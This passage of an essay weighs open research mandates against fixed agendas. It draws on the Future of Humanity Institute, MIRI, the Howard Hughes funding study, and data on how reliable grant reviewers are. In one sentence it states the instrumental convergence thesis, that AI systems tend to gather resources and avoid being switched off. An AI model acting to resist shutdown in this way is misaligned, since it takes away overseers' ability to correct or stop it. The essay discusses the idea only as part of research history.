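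The growth of MATS shows that many able young people will apply to work on somebody else's questions, at least early in their careers, when a good mentor may be worth more to them than the freedom to choose their own. They may think differently at 35, when they have their own ideas and need less training.

A defined problem can also attract researchers, and both MIRI and the Global Priorities Institute used their agendas to recruit. Some people are much better at solving a hard problem than at finding one. A strong mathematician might happily spend two years on one of MIRI's six topics but never apply to a programme that asks her to decide what matters most for the long-term future. An institute that hires only people who want complete freedom would not recruit her.

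### Competition from companies

In AI research, organisations that offer freedom must compete with companies that offer much more money and computing power. Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. This compares students with employees, but the gap is far larger than the 20 per cent of pay that startup recruits gave up. A researcher who would accept a 20 per cent pay cut for freedom may not accept one of 80 per cent.

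Freedom to choose any question is worth less to a researcher who lacks the computing power to answer the ones she finds most interesting. Training one of the most advanced models in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department could afford. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry if they want to study such models. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, but the belief that industry is necessary still influences where people apply.

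Companies did not always ask researchers to give up freedom. In the early 2010s, DeepMind attracted people who wanted to study alignment by offering them dedicated research time, freedom to pursue the subject, and more resources and prestige than a university could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. From around 2022, the companies tightened control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start.

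The companies have nonetheless continued to recruit safety researchers. This fits Roach and Sauermann's finding that scientists who prefer industry care more about salary and resources, but the recruits may still value freedom. Some may dislike the restrictions but accept them to get access to the most capable models. Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research try to attract people who don't think the access is worth the restrictions, by offering something like academic freedom and the chance to work quickly on current AI systems.

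### Academics who stay away

Other researchers avoid the field because they distrust the community around it. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Transformer had little obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust, since most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the community it criticises.

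Several of the community's habits make it hard for outsiders to join. Many of its researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area or London, where they often share friends and houses as well as offices. They post much of their work on LessWrong, an internet forum that also hosts material many academics find strange or offensive. A related site, the AI Alignment Forum, is more selective. Its moderators say that newcomers must earn existing members' trust before joining, even if they work on alignment professionally. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

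Freedom of direction would do little to attract an academic who already chooses her own questions at her university and worries that colleagues will think less of her if she joins. Publishing in journals she respects, or having senior people from her discipline on the staff, would probably do more to persuade her. Some people who joined the Research Scholars Programme felt the lack of this. A philosopher there felt academically isolated at times, and another scholar needed time to get used to the programme's "extremely consequentialist flavour", meaning its habit of judging everything by results.

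Recruiting through friends is easier, but it makes the problem worse. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for the research group Dovetail, told Transformer that taking someone he already knows is much easier because he has to vet a stranger from the internet. A small team with no administrators may have little choice, but a strong candidate from an unfamiliar department then needs a better application than an equally strong friend of the director.

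The Research Scholars Programme recruited more widely than its reputation for belonging to a close community might suggest. One of the selectors recalled, without checking the records, that just under half of the scholars were unknown to the selection committee before they applied, and that about half of the rest had had only one conversation with a committee member. One of the first nine scholars was pleasantly surprised by this, having thought the effective altruism movement too insular. Finding these people required an open call and a committee willing to read some 250 applications, mostly from people it did not know.

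## Do open mandates find more neglected ideas?

Excellent researchers who are free to choose their own questions can still choose the ones their colleagues are already asking. Defenders of the open mandate think this freedom will more often lead researchers to ideas that a manager or grant panel would have missed. Nobody has tested that claim on existential-risk researchers. The closest numerical evidence comes from American biomedicine, where two funders supported accomplished scientists on very different terms.

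### The Howard Hughes study

In *Incentives and Creativity*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal.

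Nintil, a blog that reviews the study at length, gives the practical details. A candidate for Howard Hughes submits a CV and about 3,000 words on a broad research programme. A sample application for an R01, the standard NIH grant, is more than five times as long and describes a specific project. Howard Hughes appoints people for seven years and renews more than 80 per cent of them, so the median investigator has 16 years of support. Anyone it doesn't renew gets two more years of funding to wind down. An R01 usually lasts five years, and the chance of renewal starts at about 30 per cent.

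If a biologist on an R01 grant abandons a productive line of work to pursue an odd result and has nothing to show by her first review, she will probably lose the grant. Howard Hughes investigators described their first review as rather lax; reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had started new projects with uncertain payoffs. The second review depended much more on results.

The study compares 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The two groups still differed, so Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for the differences in two ways.

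*Propensity-score weighting* makes the comparison group more like the investigators. The economists estimated each scientist's probability of a Howard Hughes appointment from facts such as career age, gender, past NIH funding and number of high-impact papers as last author (in biology, usually the head of the laboratory). They then gave more weight to comparison scientists with a high probability. In one common version, a comparison scientist with probability *p* gets the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), so someone with a 50 per cent chance of appointment counts as 1 and someone with a 10 per cent chance counts as one ninth.

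*Difference-in-differences* compares the changes in two groups rather than their levels. If investigators went from four highly cited papers in the five years before appointment to nine in the five years after, a gain of five, while similar scientists went from three to five, a gain of two, the estimated effect would be three papers. This method removes any advantage that stays constant over time, but it assumes that both groups would have gained equally without the appointments.

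On the economists' preferred estimates, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total output by 39 per cent and the number of papers in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. It also raised the number of flops by 35 per cent. A flop is a paper that, allowing for its age, drew fewer citations than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Bolder research should produce both more failures and more successes, so the increase in flops is harder to explain if Howard Hughes merely chose scientists who would have excelled anyway.

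The economists also looked for signs of new directions. The keywords on the investigators' papers were more novel than those on the comparison scientists' papers, and changed more after appointment. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work. These results are the most relevant to neglected ideas, but they measure neglect only indirectly, because a new keyword may mark a subject that many laboratories have just entered, and an old one, such as malaria, may cover questions that few people study.

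### How much of the effect comes from selection

Nintil found the 96 per cent figure suspiciously large, and was surprised that a paper with more than 400 citations seemed to have attracted no serious criticism. The figure depends partly on the method. An ordinary difference-in-differences analysis in the same paper puts the gain in top papers at 43 per cent, which is still substantial. That analysis found no statistically significant difference in keyword novelty, though it had less power to detect one.

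A more serious problem is how far apart the two groups were at the start. These ratios, which Nintil worked out from the paper, compare the average investigator with the average comparison scientist before any weighting:

| Measure | Before appointment | By the end of their careers |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Papers in the most-cited 5 per cent | 1.76 | 2.05 |
| Papers in the most-cited 1 per cent | 2.28 | 2.65 |
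| NIH funding | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Before Howard Hughes appointed them, the investigators already had more than twice as many top papers as the scientists they were compared with. The best of the 73 investigators ended with 144 papers in the most-cited 1 per cent, and the best of the 393 comparison scientists with 38. If the groups were alike, one would expect the larger one to contain some people as good as the best investigators.

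Weighting can correct only for differences the economists could observe. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute interviewed its candidates, and the interviewers may have noticed something that citation and grant records don't show. The economists' model of who would be appointed explained only about 16 per cent of the variation, and Nintil doubts that the rest was chance.

Nintil compares this to picking fund managers. Among the hundred with the best returns over five years, some are skilled and some were lucky, but their records look the same. Over the next five years, the lucky ones will fall back towards the average. If the Howard Hughes Medical Institute could recognise skill in an interview, its investigators' output would keep rising while the comparison group's fell, and difference-in-differences would count the gap as an effect of the funding. The comparison scientists' output of top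 papers did decline, and Nintil criticises the paper for not explaining why.

Azoulay and colleagues recognised much of this themselves, admitting that the committee might spot people who were about to branch out before their publications showed it. In that case, both the hits and the flops would have happened anyway. But they pointed out that the two groups were closely matched in the novelty of their topics and the breadth of their citations. They added that universities nominated the candidates and had few places to fill, so scientists who loved exploring could not simply put themselves forward. Nintil replies that a university that knows what kind of scientist the Howard Hughes Medical Institute favours will nominate that kind.

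Even if the whole effect is real, freedom of topic may account for only part of it. Howard Hughes investigators also received long-term support, more money and a famous name. The Future of Humanity Institute gave its researchers freedom of topic but only short contracts, and Sandberg estimates that it offered an extension to only about 30 per cent of the people it hired. He defends this policy because it let the institute take a chance on people who might not work out. But a researcher who expects to leave in two years has some reason to avoid a question that needs six. The Howard Hughes results support combining freedom of topic with long-term security, and hardly anyone in existential-risk research has had both.

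It is also unclear whether the model would work for many more people. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports about 250 investigators at a time, from a very large profession, and Azoulay has said he does not know how well the model would scale. An institute in a small field has to go further down its list of candidates to fill even twenty posts. Its candidates may be 26 years old, without the track record that Howard Hughes requires.

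### The Pioneer Award

The NIH Director's Pioneer Award funds people rather than projects, paying about $700,000 a year for five years. An official evaluation that Nintil summarises covered 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. Its comparison groups included finalists who did not win, R01 holders with similar records, R01 holders drawn at random, and Howard Hughes investigators. To avoid relying on citations alone, the evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 of the groups' papers for impact and innovation.

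Across all the measures, Nintil ranks the Pioneers about level with the Howard Hughes investigators, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and randomly chosen R01 holders. Half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1 per cent of journals, compared with 30 per cent for the matched group. But the same money spent on random R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations in total. The finalists also had somewhat weaker records than the winners before the award, so selection could still explain part of the gap between them.

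The right comparison depends on how value is distributed among papers. If a hundred ordinary papers are worth more in total than one exceptional paper, the NIH should spread its money. Sandberg thinks importance is often so unequal that the best option is worth many times the second best. If that is true of research ideas, an existential-risk funder should care mostly about exceptional papers. The evaluation does not settle this, because it has no figure for exceptional papers per dollar.

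The evaluators also asked what happened to unsuccessful applicants. About 80 per cent pursued at least part of their proposed research, and 24 per cent pursued all of it, with other grants or no funding. Many of these ideas therefore did not need a special award. However, 7 of the 21 Pioneers who answered an earlier survey had changed what they were working on, which a normal project grant would have made harder.

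Some theorists favour the opposite policy. Nintil describes a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending them early if they show little promise. In the model, the funder's policy does not affect which projects scientists propose. But a scientist who knows the funder will judge her after a year will not propose an idea that needs five years, so the funder may never see the best candidates for a breakthrough.

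### How AI risk became a research area

The Future of Humanity Institute left a record of what its researchers chose to study, though it did not publish controlled comparisons. Its best-known success is its work on AI risk. The subject had interested members for years but became a core part of their academic work only when AI grew from one chapter into the main subject of the book Bostrom had begun in 2009.

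A study group discussed drafts of the book and wrote papers of its own. In January 2011 the institute circulated an early manuscript at its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical safety. Researchers at the institute also set out in academic terms two claims that others had been discussing less formally. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as gaining resources and not being switched off.

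*Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Many AI researchers still doubted that safety was a real science, so the institute's staff began to publish regularly at AI conferences. Ough counts them among the first people to do empirical work on alignment. Jan Leike, who spent time at the institute, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Owain Evans and two research scholars helped build a test of whether models answer truthfully.

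This is a strong record, but the institute did not discover the alignment problem. MIRI was working on it before the institute opened, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's conference on catastrophic risks in 2008. Sandberg writes that on many topics the institute was not the only early actor, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field. The institute's own contribution, which may help a neglected idea more than discovering it does, was to show that respectable academics could study a subject they had ignored and to keep a place open for it until they did.

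MIRI worked on the same neglected problem with a much narrower plan, so an open mandate was not the only way to reach it. MIRI's founders needed the freedom to choose that problem, but not an institute full of people with different interests.

### From AI governance to brain emulation

Even a perfect technical method would not help if companies and governments did not use it, so members also took up AI governance. In 2016 Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams and found that each team may have reason to favour haste over caution when the winner takes everything. The governance programme started in 2017 and within a few years had produced a report on malicious uses of AI, a study that corrected several misconceptions about China's abilities, and a proposal for sharing very large AI profits with the public. In 2021 the team became an independent organisation, the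 Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg describes how the field grew from a small team, mainly at the institute, to a worldwide network of think tanks.

Researchers with an open mandate saw that the subject needed attention, and Dafoe's team, which worked from a published research agenda almost from the start, then developed it. This history is stronger evidence for freedom in choosing subjects than for giving every researcher who works on them the same freedom.

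Work on whole brain emulation had a more modest result. The idea is to scan a brain in enough detail to copy its functional structure into software that would work as the brain did. The institute held a workshop on it in May 2007, and the next year Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap of what it would require. Few other philosophy departments would have hosted this work. The field remained small and specialised, but many of the original participants returned for a second workshop in 2023, and Sandberg reports that some of the 2007 speculation had become practical.

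It is hard to say whether this idea was neglected in the sense that matters. It certainly received little work, but its importance depends on whether anyone can emulate a human brain before other forms of AI make doing so irrelevant. The same doubt applies to the institute's papers on extraterrestrial civilisations. These were connected to the mission because if intelligent life is common but nobody survives long enough to be seen, humanity's own prospects look worse. In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that current uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence leaves a good chance that the universe is nearly empty, which weakens that inference. The result is relevant to the mission, but curious people would have enjoyed working on the question anyway, and Ough reports that the office whiteboards held notes on interstellar war and on music in a world with more than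 one dimension of time.

The institute was better than many at dropping topics. Members moved on from enhancement because they thought it less important than AI and saw that the academic debate about it had settled into fixed positions. A project on future technology led Carl Frey and Michael Osborne to the widely quoted estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation, and another Oxford programme continued that research. Sandberg describes the pattern as finding a topic early, showing that progress is possible and moving on once others have taken it up. A department that hires a specialist in one subject for forty years would find this very hard.

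Sandberg also credits the institute with inventing many ideas that are now common in discussions of the future. One is the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose ten laboratories each decide separately whether to publish a dangerous result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Adding equally careful laboratories raises that chance unless they coordinate.

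But some of the most important items on Sandberg's list are older than the institute. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, and the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, in 2002. In 2003 he argued that losing the long-term future would destroy an enormous amount of value. He was then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, without an institute to protect him. The institute's record therefore looks at least partly like a selection effect, since someone who had already had several such ideas was likely to have more wherever he worked.

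### The early years against the later ones

The institute's funding became much freer over time. In its first twenty months, when grants were restricted, it produced 40 journal papers, about one for every two months of a researcher's time, and had another 32 in preparation. Sandberg gives no similar count for the years after 2017, and a count would be weak evidence about neglected ideas, since researchers wrote some of the early papers mainly to satisfy a grant.

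It is more useful to see when the main ideas appeared:

| Subject | Taken up | Main funding at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | 2007 | Restricted grants and the Martin School | A small specialist field |
| AI risk | About 2009–2011 | Martin School | *Superintelligence* and a large research area |
| Automation of jobs | From 2011 | Martin School technology programme | A separate Oxford programme |
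| AI governance | 2017 | Open Philanthropy | An independent centre |

The institute's most influential work came before its freest period, but the comparison is too confounded to show that money with few conditions does not produce better ideas. The staff grew from four to about 40. AI was advancing quickly in the later years, which gave any sensible group more to work on. Earlier ideas have also had longer to spread. The earlier work itself helped to bring about the freer period, because the success of *Superintelligence* helped to attract the later money. The hiring freeze then interrupted the free period after about three years.

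A controlled comparison would need two similar groups working at the same time, one with restricted funding and one without, and judges who rated their ideas years later without knowing which group had produced them. It would also need a record of the failures. Sandberg's history naturally focuses on topics that grew, and nobody can say how many years of free research went into topics that didn't. Bostrom kept a running score for the institute on a whiteboard. The score rose slowly over the years and fell after setbacks, but he told Ough that its workings were "shrouded in mystery".

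### The drift towards easy problems

The institute took up AI risk when few academics wanted to study it. Thousands of people now work on AI safety, and some of its veterans think most of them have chosen the wrong problems. In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which compares the field to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would develop a real paradigm and then progress much faster. He wrote that this hope was "basically dead", because the approaches that spread tackled easy problems rather than the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

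He describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. Alice spends several months on how to make an AI reveal what it knows, even when its answers could mislead people. She learns why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their claims. He gets a few small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays. After several years the field is full of people like Bob, and they train the new researchers.

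Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* objected. One thought Wentworth was far too confident that either of those approaches had failed. The commenter argued that researchers often give up at the first apparent obstacle, and that a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work. Another drew a comparison with language technology, where experts long dismissed neural networks as a shallow trick that avoided the real problem of meaning, but the networks turned out to be the way forward. Some of the papers that now look most important, including the one on how performance improves with scale, attracted little attention when they appeared.

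Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment even the most popular work was poor. He proposed judging a result by whether it would still be useful once the rest of the problem had been solved and many other things had changed. He thought most work on making present systems behave well failed this test. He made an exception for interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and said it might plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

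That concession weakens the claim that the field has gone astray, since interpretability is one of its most popular subjects. Wentworth also relied on his own judgement of which problems are hard and which matter, and did not count papers or compare researchers on different funding terms. Still, the story of Alice and Bob describes a real form of selection, which could easily happen in any field where researchers can see whether they are producing results but not whether the results matter.

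The story also complicates the case for freedom. Many alignment researchers have limited freedom because they depend on short grants, mentors and companies, all of which reward visible progress. One commenter pointed out that it is hard to fund someone whose good work others won't understand for years. A physics student who wanted to contribute could think of nothing to do except apply to MATS, and feared that this would lead straight to the streetlight. An open mandate would relieve these pressures. But Bob stays with debate partly because he enjoys making progress, and he would enjoy it just as much with a ten-year contract, so more freedom may only let him stay longer.

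A director could ask Bob once a year why his results would matter if the hardest part of the problem turned out as Alice fears. This path-to-impact question leaves the choice of project to him, but it could push him towards Alice's problem before anyone has an idea of how to solve it. Another commenter warned of this danger in theoretical work, which offers few signs of whether it is leading anywhere useful, and quoted the AI executive Connor Leahy's view that people reason badly in long abstract chains "without regular contact with reality". Experiments under the streetlight at least provide that contact.

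Focused agendas can also cause ideas to be neglected. A commenter who had received support from MIRI thought its goals were essential to any serious approach to alignment, but said that when MIRI all but declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was hopeless. MIRI had become so closely identified with the subject that its loss of hope discouraged others from trying. The subject might have survived better if more researchers had come to it independently.

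### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about alignment, gives a different reason to avoid the obvious problems. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, but may well release one with an illegible problem because they do not know it is there.

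Suppose an advanced system has one legible problem and one illegible problem. The company won't release the system until the legible problem is solved, which would take four years at the usual pace. Those years also give people time to notice the illegible problem. If a researcher solves the legible problem in one year, the company releases the system three years earlier, with the illegible problem still in it. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can have low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable.

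The argument depends on the company's willingness to wait. If competition would lead it to release the system anyway, the researcher has removed a real danger without bringing the release forward. Leaders may also understand a problem and accept the risk. Dai acknowledges that he simplifies by treating legibility as all or nothing, and his conclusion gets weaker the less one trusts companies to stop for the problems they can see. But to show that illegible problems are neglected, he needs only the weaker claim that people put less effort into dangers they have not noticed.

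This weaker claim strengthens the objection to choosing an agenda by surveying decision-makers. If none of them can see a given problem, they will all rate it zero, and no weighting will raise its score. A researcher with an open mandate can work on it without their approval.

A researcher who finds a neglected problem will then have to make others see it. Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists problems he has tried to bring to people's attention. They include the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking care to avoid catastrophe, and the question of whether AI systems will be good at philosophy, which he thinks is still largely illegible "and hence neglected". He doubted that anyone could make all of these problems clear to the right people, even with the greatest effort, but he had some hope that future AI advisers might understand them.

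Dai's experience suggests that freedom to find a neglected problem does little good unless somebody also works on explaining it. The Future of Humanity Institute succeeded in explaining AI risk because Bostrom wrote a book that outsiders wanted to read and its staff went to skeptics' conferences. An employer who funds this kind of work must also accept that, for some years, it will be hard to tell whether a researcher has found a danger that everyone else missed or has imagined one.

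## Can good research taste be recognised when selecting people?

An employer with an open mandate makes its most important decision about research when it hires. A director with an agenda can replace a project that has stopped making sense, but nobody has the job of overruling a free researcher who chooses a poor question. Her colleagues may express doubts, but she may not find out for years that she chose badly. The open mandate therefore works only if recruiters can tell who will choose good questions, often before the candidates have chosen many.

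### What taste consists of

Choosing a topic is the most visible use of research taste, but Marta, the invented virologist, also needs it to decide whether an odd result deserves another month, whether three failed attempts mean the idea is wrong, and which comparison would convince a sceptic. Her judgement is partly a quick feeling of interest or boredom and partly knowledge she could explain, such as why a planned experiment cannot separate two theories. She also needs a picture of what her field lacks, and enough confidence to carry on when early attempts fail. Confidence is the easiest of these for an interviewer to see, but it is a poor guide because researchers tend to become sure of their ideas well before the ideas are good.

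People learn taste mostly by making research decisions and seeing how they turn out, which takes much longer for some decisions than for others. A researcher may know by the evening that she designed a bad experiment, but may not know for a year or more that she chose a bad project. By the age of 26, she may have designed a hundred experiments but chosen only two or three projects.

A mentor can speed this up. Before asking for advice, the student writes down what she expects the mentor to say, and if the answer is different, she works out why. She can also practise on published papers by guessing the method and result before reading on, though journals publish few failures, so she will mostly see decisions that worked out. Keeping a written record of her predictions helps too, because people easily forget having been wrong.

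Taste also transfers imperfectly between subjects. Curiosity and a habit of looking for surprises are useful anywhere, but people learn which virology experiments are worth running by doing virology. In a subject that changes as quickly as AI, even experienced researchers' judgement can go out of date within a few years. An excellent record in physics is therefore only modest evidence that a candidate will choose good questions about AI governance.

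This makes it hard to select people for research taste. Selectors can ask candidates to pick the best of five proposals, which tests whether they can recognise a good idea but not whether they will come up with one. Selectors can also watch candidates plan an experiment. But success under an open mandate depends mostly on choosing good projects, the part of taste that people learn most slowly and that there is least evidence of when they apply.

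### How good does selection have to be?

In an invented example, a free researcher with good taste produces work worth 10 units, and one without it produces nothing of value. Anyone who works on an agenda produces 3 units, whatever their taste, because somebody else has chosen a reasonable question. If a share *q* of free researchers have good taste, free researchers produce 10*q* units on average. Freedom therefore produces more than an agenda only if more than 30 per cent of the people hired have good taste.

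Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them have good research taste. The employer screens them and hires at random from those who pass. A weaker screen passes 60 per cent of the applicants with good taste and 30 per cent of the rest, while a stronger one passes 80 per cent and 10 per cent.

| Selection | Good taste, passed | Others, passed | Share with good taste | Average value if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
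| None | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Weaker screen | 60 | 270 | 18% | 1.8 |
| Weaker screen, used twice | 36 | 81 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Stronger screen | 80 | 90 | 47% | 4.7 |

The weaker screen is twice as likely to select an applicant with good research taste as one without it. But applicants without it are so numerous that they still fill most of the places, and the employer would do better to set an agenda than to give researchers freedom. Screening applicants a second time, independently and with the same screen, is just enough to make freedom worthwhile.

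The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an applicant has good taste start at 1 to 9, and the employer needs at least 3 to 7, which is about 3.9 times higher. Each screen multiplies the odds by the share of good candidates it passes divided by the share of others it passes. The weaker screen multiplies them by 2, which is too little. Two independent uses of it multiply them by 4, and the stronger screen multiplies them by 8, so either is enough.

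The interviewers' independence matters a great deal. If the second interviewer trained under the first, she will probably like the same people for the same reasons. Suppose that, among those who passed the first interview, she passes 80 per cent of the candidates with good taste and 60 per cent of the others. That leaves 48 candidates with good taste and 162 without, so the share with good taste rises only from 18 to 23 per cent, which is still too low to justify research freedom.

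A better pool of applicants helps about as much as screening them a second time. If 20 per cent of applicants had good taste, 33 per cent of those selected by a single use of the weaker screen would have it.

The 30 per cent threshold depends on the invented values. If free researchers without good taste still produced 1 unit, the threshold would fall to about 22 per cent. If the agenda were good enough to produce 5 units, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent, and even the stronger screen would not meet it. So a director who is confident in her agenda needs much better evidence of researchers' taste before she lets them ignore it.

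### How the Future of Humanity Institute chose people

Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially" in his first recruits, and then for people willing and able to work where no clear method or paradigm existed yet. It helped to be a polymath, and Sandberg was one. He and Bostrom already belonged to the same online community of transhumanists, people who hope to radically improve human biology and lifespans. At his interview, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to staff from the Faculty of Philosophy and mentioned that he could design websites. Neither topic revealed much about which research questions he would choose, and his years in the same online community as Bostrom may have been a better test of that.

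One of Bostrom's former colleagues told Ough that an outsider could not have seen the difference between Bostrom and the institute's other researchers, and that it appeared only "when you watch them in discussion". If so, working with candidates is a much better way to judge their research taste than interviewing them for an hour.

Sandberg lists the qualities the institute valued, including good ideas, intellectual honesty, attention to what is important and interest in other disciplines. It wanted people who could contribute on many subjects. Most of these qualities are easier to see in daily conversation than on a CV. However, Sandberg says the university's insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes practically blocked the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups. Screening by credentials may also have kept out some applicants with good taste.

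The institute reassessed researchers when their contracts ended. Sandberg says that dismissing anyone at the university was "basically impossible", so contracts of two or three years were the only way to part with people who turned out not to fit. He thinks the short contracts also put off careerists and favoured people who loved the work. Only about 30 per cent of recruits were offered an extension, so most of the selection may have happened after hiring.

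Such a trial period can be worthwhile, but it reduces output while it lasts. Suppose the institute hires 100 people with the weaker screen, so that 18 have good taste. If it keeps 80 per cent of those 18 and 20 per cent of the others after the first contract, it will have about 31 people, close to the proportion Sandberg gives, and 47 per cent of them will have good taste. But during the first contract, the recruits produce only 1.8 units each, instead of the 3 they could have produced on an agenda. If the people it keeps stay for one more contract, the average over all the contracts is about 2.5 units. If they stay for three more, it is about 3.2. On these numbers, a trial produces more than an agenda only if the institute can keep its best people for a long time, and the Future of Humanity Institute often couldn't promise that.

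The example also overstates what a director can learn in two or three years, because she will often have to judge a researcher's conversation and early drafts rather than results. The actual figure of 30 per cent doesn't measure how well the institute judged taste either, because contracts can lapse for other reasons, such as money or a change of plans.

A member quoted by Sandberg thought nobody could copy the institute from a template, because it depended on "having the right (rare) people and a particular intellectual culture". In this member's view, shielding researchers from outside constraints helps only once those people are there, and an administrator who reproduced the structure without them would achieve nothing. This view counts against adopting the open mandate as a general policy, but it is hard to test, because a defender can always explain a failed copy by saying that it hired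 the wrong people.

The institute's job advertisements attracted great interest, but Sandberg recalls that candidates often seemed too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. The Research Scholars Programme was partly a response to this. It gave promising people two years to develop the breadth that the institute could not find among applicants, and it let senior staff observe them in discussion for much longer than an interview allows.

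### What grant reviewers can foresee

No one has compared what existential-risk organisations thought of their applicants with what those applicants later achieved. The best evidence comes from grant review, where experts have judged many thousands of proposals and economists could look up the results. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers judge a written project as well as a person, and success is usually measured by citations, which a neglected idea may not attract for a long time. But reviewers, much like people selecting researchers, must guess from a few pages which research will prove worthwhile.

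The most favourable result comes from an analysis of about 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to the review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, reviewer scores one standard deviation worse were associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents. The analysis controlled for each applicant's past publications, grants, career stage and institution, so the reviewers were seeing something that was not already on the CV.

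A later reanalysis of the same data is much less encouraging. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* considers only the grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, where the real competition happens. There were 102,740 of these, according to the magazine Lab Manager. Each percentile point worse was associated with about 0.13 fewer publications and 9.6 fewer citations, but scores accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity between grants.

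The two findings are compatible. A difference of ten percentile points in the score corresponds to almost a hundred citations on average, which matters to a funder with thousands of grants. But individual grants differ by several hundred citations for other reasons, so the score is a very weak guide to how many citations any one grant will produce. An existential-risk institute that fills ten posts is much closer to judging a single grant than to funding thousands, so it cannot rely on the average difference appearing among its hires.

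*Alternative models* adds that most of the predictive power lay in the top 2 per cent of scores, with essentially none between 2 and 20 per cent. In that wider group, scores would rank the more productive of two grants higher about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Even the result for the top 2 per cent may partly reflect fame, because well-known scientists receive better scores and more citations.

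The Research Scholars Programme accepted about 4 per cent of applicants to its second cohort. If selecting people resembles scoring grants, the committee had to distinguish between the strongest applicants, which experts find hard. The applicants were also young and had little reputation to judge them by. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's interviewers, whose skill is one rival explanation for its investigators' success, were at least choosing among scientists with established records.

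Reviewers are better at recognising weak work than strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of the difference arises because the fundable scores covered a much narrower range of the scale than the rest.

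For an institute with an open mandate, however, the main problem is telling which clever applicants have good taste. A committee that selects for brainpower will easily remove the weak applicants, but some of those who remain will spend three years on an elegant question that hardly matters. They may be just as impressive in an interview as the applicants with good taste.

### How much reviewers disagree

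Committee members who disagree about a candidate cannot all be right, so their disagreement limits how accurate they can be. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They fixed their questions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, rather than from who happened to read them or on what day. Researchers commonly treat 0.75 as good. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier figures for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. An average of several reviewers is more reliable, by a standard formula:

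*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's rating and *R* is the reliability of the average rating from *k* reviewers. If *r* is 0.26, three reviewers reach only 0.51, and a funder needs nine to pass 0.75. Over the range of values given earlier for *r*, it would need between 6 and 15. Few small institutes could find even nine qualified people to read every application.

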